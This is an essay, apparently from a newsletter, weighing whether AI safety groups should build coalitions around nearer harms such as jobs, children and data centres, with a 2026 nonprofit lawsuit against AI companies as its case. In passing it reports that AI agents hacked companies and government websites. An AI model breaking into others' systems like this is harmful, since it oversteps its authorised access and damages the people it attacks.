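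On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs were the Alliance for Secure AI, which already worked on advanced AI; Public Citizen, a consumer group with programmes on drug prices, trade, climate and much else; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

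The nonprofits' complaint mentions products that "could kill us all" and a permanent loss of control. But the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) goes on to name biological weapons and cyberattacks. Judges are more comfortable with harm that has already happened, and AI agents had recently hacked companies and government websites. The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers.

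That law gives the plaintiffs an unusual reason to stress what they gave up by widening their missions. A private organization can sue under it only after losing money or property, and California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that staff time spent responding to a threat can count. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the companies' models. That claim helps their case more than describing AI as a natural part of their missions, as they might when appealing to donors.

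All these groups rely on warnings from the companies they attack. The lawsuit cites the executives' own statements about destroying humanity, and Greer said people couldn't trust anything the billionaires said but should take them seriously about the danger. It can be reasonable to distrust a company but believe its warnings, because a manufacturer that admits its product is dangerous is usually speaking against its own interests. But if AI ethics researchers are right that such talk is hype, the new allies are treating marketing as evidence.

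### The case for leading with nearer harms

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer in spring 2026, sets out the argument for a broad movement. Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks warnings of catastrophe will never outweigh the industry's money unless voters support them. He expects protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to draw the crowds. In his view, these issues are symptoms of the problem that AI safety groups worry about, which is that a few investors and executives answer to nobody.

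John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, agrees. Extinction is his main concern, but he wants to take "side roads to get to the destination". Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to talk about AI, adds that a movement has to include the people AI affects most, few of whom work in AI safety.

An experiment supports their view of what moves people to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, reported on 3,467 British adults whom it had randomly assigned to read about different harms from AI. The researchers scored each harm by how willing it made readers to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative to the highest result, rather than percentages of people who would act. The order is still clear,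 and more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

In a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, extinction came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. Seismic later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so it isn't neutral, but its finding matches the British one.

Turnout at protests is weaker evidence, although supporters of a broad movement often cite it. About 300 people came to a London protest in February 2026, the largest that PauseAI, a campaign to halt frontier AI development, had yet held. A petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania gathered 1,800 signatures, but signing a petition takes much less effort than marching through London. Miller (2026), in *Quick takes*, also explained beforehand that the London protest was a joint event with Pull the Plug, a group that works mainly on current harms. Its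 turnout is therefore little evidence of how many people would protest about extinction risk alone, or about a wider set of concerns.

The experiment shows that people will sign a petition after reading about pollution. But the whole strategy depends on those people later supporting limits on superintelligence, and nobody has tested whether they will, or whether they will be satisfied once a company promises to use less water.

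### The case against

In September 2025, Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, published an essay titled "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' high credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He told Transformer he also fears an "omnicause" in which extinction would be the first item dropped from the final law. McCoy answers that Congress will write a law anyway and will listen to whichever groups turn up.

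The history of nuclear testing supports both men, because it shows that a campaign against a nearer harm can win a law and still leave the larger danger in place. Fear of fallout drew in people who might never have joined a campaign about nuclear strategy, and it helped to produce the 1963 test ban treaty. But the superpowers then moved their tests underground and kept building weapons, while much of the public lost interest.

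Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI, expects something similar from the campaign against data centres. He considers its effect on AI safety "neutral to somewhat negative", though he stresses his uncertainty. When the news site Heatmap let opponents of data centres explain their opposition in their own words, very few gave reasons related to AI safety. Most local bans move the data centre elsewhere. Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by five to ten hours, even if none of the blocked centres were built elsewhere.

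Masley also worries that a politician who bans data centres will look tough on AI companies to voters, and so may see no need for a second bill on the models themselves. He concedes that the public might get both. Food & Water Watch is slight evidence that it could, since the group opposed data centres and later demanded a ban on superintelligence.

His other objection is about honesty. He thinks popular claims about how much water and energy AI uses are often wrong, and that AI safety people should refuse to repeat them even when doing so would help their cause. A safety group that repeats an ally's bad statistic about water gives listeners a reason to doubt its other statistics. Partners in a coalition can each stick to claims they have checked, but this is harder for a group that has adopted an ally's subject as its own.

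People who care about other AI harms also fear that data centres will draw attention away from those harms. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders welcome the protests but worry that they obscure the political and financial power of AI companies.

Some AI safety advocates argue that their demands, such as strict limits on who may own advanced chips and a deal with China to halt frontier development, make sense only to people who understand what superintelligence is. On this view, a voter angry about an electricity bill has no reason to accept either measure, and a campaign about nearer harms attracts people who will stop supporting it as soon as they see what it proposes.

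This argument overstates how much the public needs to understand. Most people who support cutting emissions couldn't explain the greenhouse effect in any detail, and "don't build something smarter than yourself" is easier to grasp. The argument is more convincing when applied to legislators and officials, who have to write the rules and could easily write ones that don't address the problem.

### Alliances that depend on a vague word

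Opponents of a broad movement often warn of a "conflationary alliance". The term comes from *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023). Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had asked roughly thirty people over ten years what they meant by "consciousness". He recalled 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake, and the sense of where one's body is. When he told people about the other answers, over 80% seemed surprised.

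Nearly all of them thought consciousness was valuable, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection while meaning different things by "conscious". Critch argues that such an alliance grows because of this confusion, and that its members resist attempts to define the word because a definition would split them into smaller groups. He mentions that "safety" might work the same way but doesn't pursue the idea.

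Critch's evidence is thin. He took few notes, wrote the answers down from memory and mostly spoke to academics. One reader voted against the post because of its method but found the idea useful. The interviews support only the first half of the theory, that people mean different things by the same word, and the claim that alliances resist defining the word is Critch's interpretation.

A mixed coalition is conflationary only if members would leave once somebody defined its key word. A union and a church that back the same bill, knowing that they disagree, are an ordinary coalition. By this test, the 33 principles are safer than a slogan such as "pro-human AI", because each member can see from them what the others want.

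The word "superintelligence" is riskier because its definitions differ. The October 2025 statement described systems that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can match or exceed people across "a broad range" of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The best models of late 2026 might already meet the second definition, so someone who supported the statement but wants to keep today's AI tools could find the bill far too strict. The Trump administration adds to the confusion by using "super intelligence" for all AI.

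### Groups that kept a single demand

ControlAI, a British campaign group, tells legislators about the risk of extinction from AI and asks them to prevent superintelligence. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its plan for approaching legislators, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most politicians have never heard of the risk. If so, the main job is to inform them, and groups that soften the message to look respectable are solving the wrong problem. With a staff of three, the campaign persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public.

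This is good evidence that a plain warning of extinction doesn't put off every politician. It doesn't show that a broader message would have done worse, and legislators risk little by voicing support before there is a vote. MIRI's meeting with Sanders is a stronger example, since he went on to propose the ban. But he had also been campaigning against data centres, so his interest in AI didn't begin with extinction.

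PauseAI has also kept to a single demand, but it has struggled to raise money. A reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for support, asked how the group was telling its volunteers that its funds would last only until October. Donors may dislike protest whatever its message, so the shortage doesn't prove that a single demand is hard to fund.

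ControlAI and PauseAI both signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has 33 principles, but kept campaigning on a single issue, much as the specialists in Levitsky's Chicago study did. Joseph Miller of PauseAI found that most people in AI safety favour such joint work in theory, but have misgivings when they meet partners who don't emphasize extinction.

Keeping to one cause also has a political downside, according to a reader's reply to *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that AI safety people had avoided the left and joined AI companies, which then raced one another. The reader thought they would have been warier of commercial motives if they had been part of the left. That may be true of some individuals, but an AI safety movement inside the left would probably have lost Bannon and Beck as allies.

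### Charges of insincerity

When groups with very different aims form a coalition, opponents can easily question their motives. The investor Marc Andreessen has called attempts to publicize AI risks "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". The Pro-Human AI Coalition's own language can help such critics. It lists "narrative intelligence" among its tasks and promises messages "proven to move people from concern to action". The industry could also quote Sherman's remark about side roads word for word in an advertisement.

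An AI safety group can probably best protect its credibility by saying openly which harm matters most to it and why it is working with others, since openness about motives seems to do the same for scientists who try to persuade people.

Some of the risks to these groups' reputations came from their message about extinction, not from what they said about jobs or children, and would have arisen however narrow the message was. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had written about extinction and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words.

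Officials have also treated separate complaints as one threat. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) reports that American intelligence documents warned of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" against data centres. The essay objects that a novelist suing over copyright has little in common with a town that is short of water. That objection is harder to sustain when critics have publicly formed a coalition.

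Other opponents disagree with the policy itself. The think tank ITIF (2026) called the Sanders–Casar bill "a profound mistake" that would delay medical advances and keep prices high. It would presumably have opposed the bill even if AI safety groups had never mentioned children.

### What the allies delivered

The clearest help came before the declaration existed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many of those who fought the freeze wanted to protect children, artists or the powers of the states. Their victory also left states free to pass laws on catastrophic risk, and in September California passed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents. When the Trump administration tried again to block state AI laws at the end of the year, Bannon led the Republicans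 who stopped it in Congress. The win was only partial, because Trump then signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

AI safety groups didn't have to widen their missions to get this help, because a shared opponent and a bill that threatened them all were enough to bring the allies together. Child-safety advocates had their own laws to defend, and Bannon had attacked technology companies for years.

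Allies have also brought money, though not necessarily to AI safety. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reported that the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative coalition that includes the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on AI and children's online safety. The $8 million that the Future of Life Institute is spending to win support did not come from allies. On the other side, the industry's main political fund, Leading the Future, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring. Votes may matter more than money. In October, Guardrails Action threatened candidates who wouldn't commit to safety rules with "active, mobilized opposition", according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). Democrats won back Congress the next month, but AI was one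 issue among many.

Much of the public concern would have arisen even if no AI safety group had spoken to a union. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups wrote a letter opposing the rapid growth of data centres. In February 2026, a month before the declaration, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 63% of Americans expected AI to cost jobs, The Nation reported. During the summer and autumn, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers and company leaders called for a pause.

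Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI all appear on the declaration's website, and eight months later they sued over catastrophic risk. Fight for the Future and Food & Water Watch don't appear there, but they began raising the danger to humanity in the same few months. The comparison is rough, but since groups that hadn't signed also took up the issue, a good part of the change probably came from the incidents, the executives' warnings and Sanders's bill rather than from the coalition.

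The Heat Initiative is still the best example of a new ally in the full sense. It works on children's safety and joined a coalition that had taken up that subject, then put its name and resources behind a lawsuit about losing control of AI. Support from the unions and churches would be better evidence because they have many more members, but none of them joined the lawsuit.
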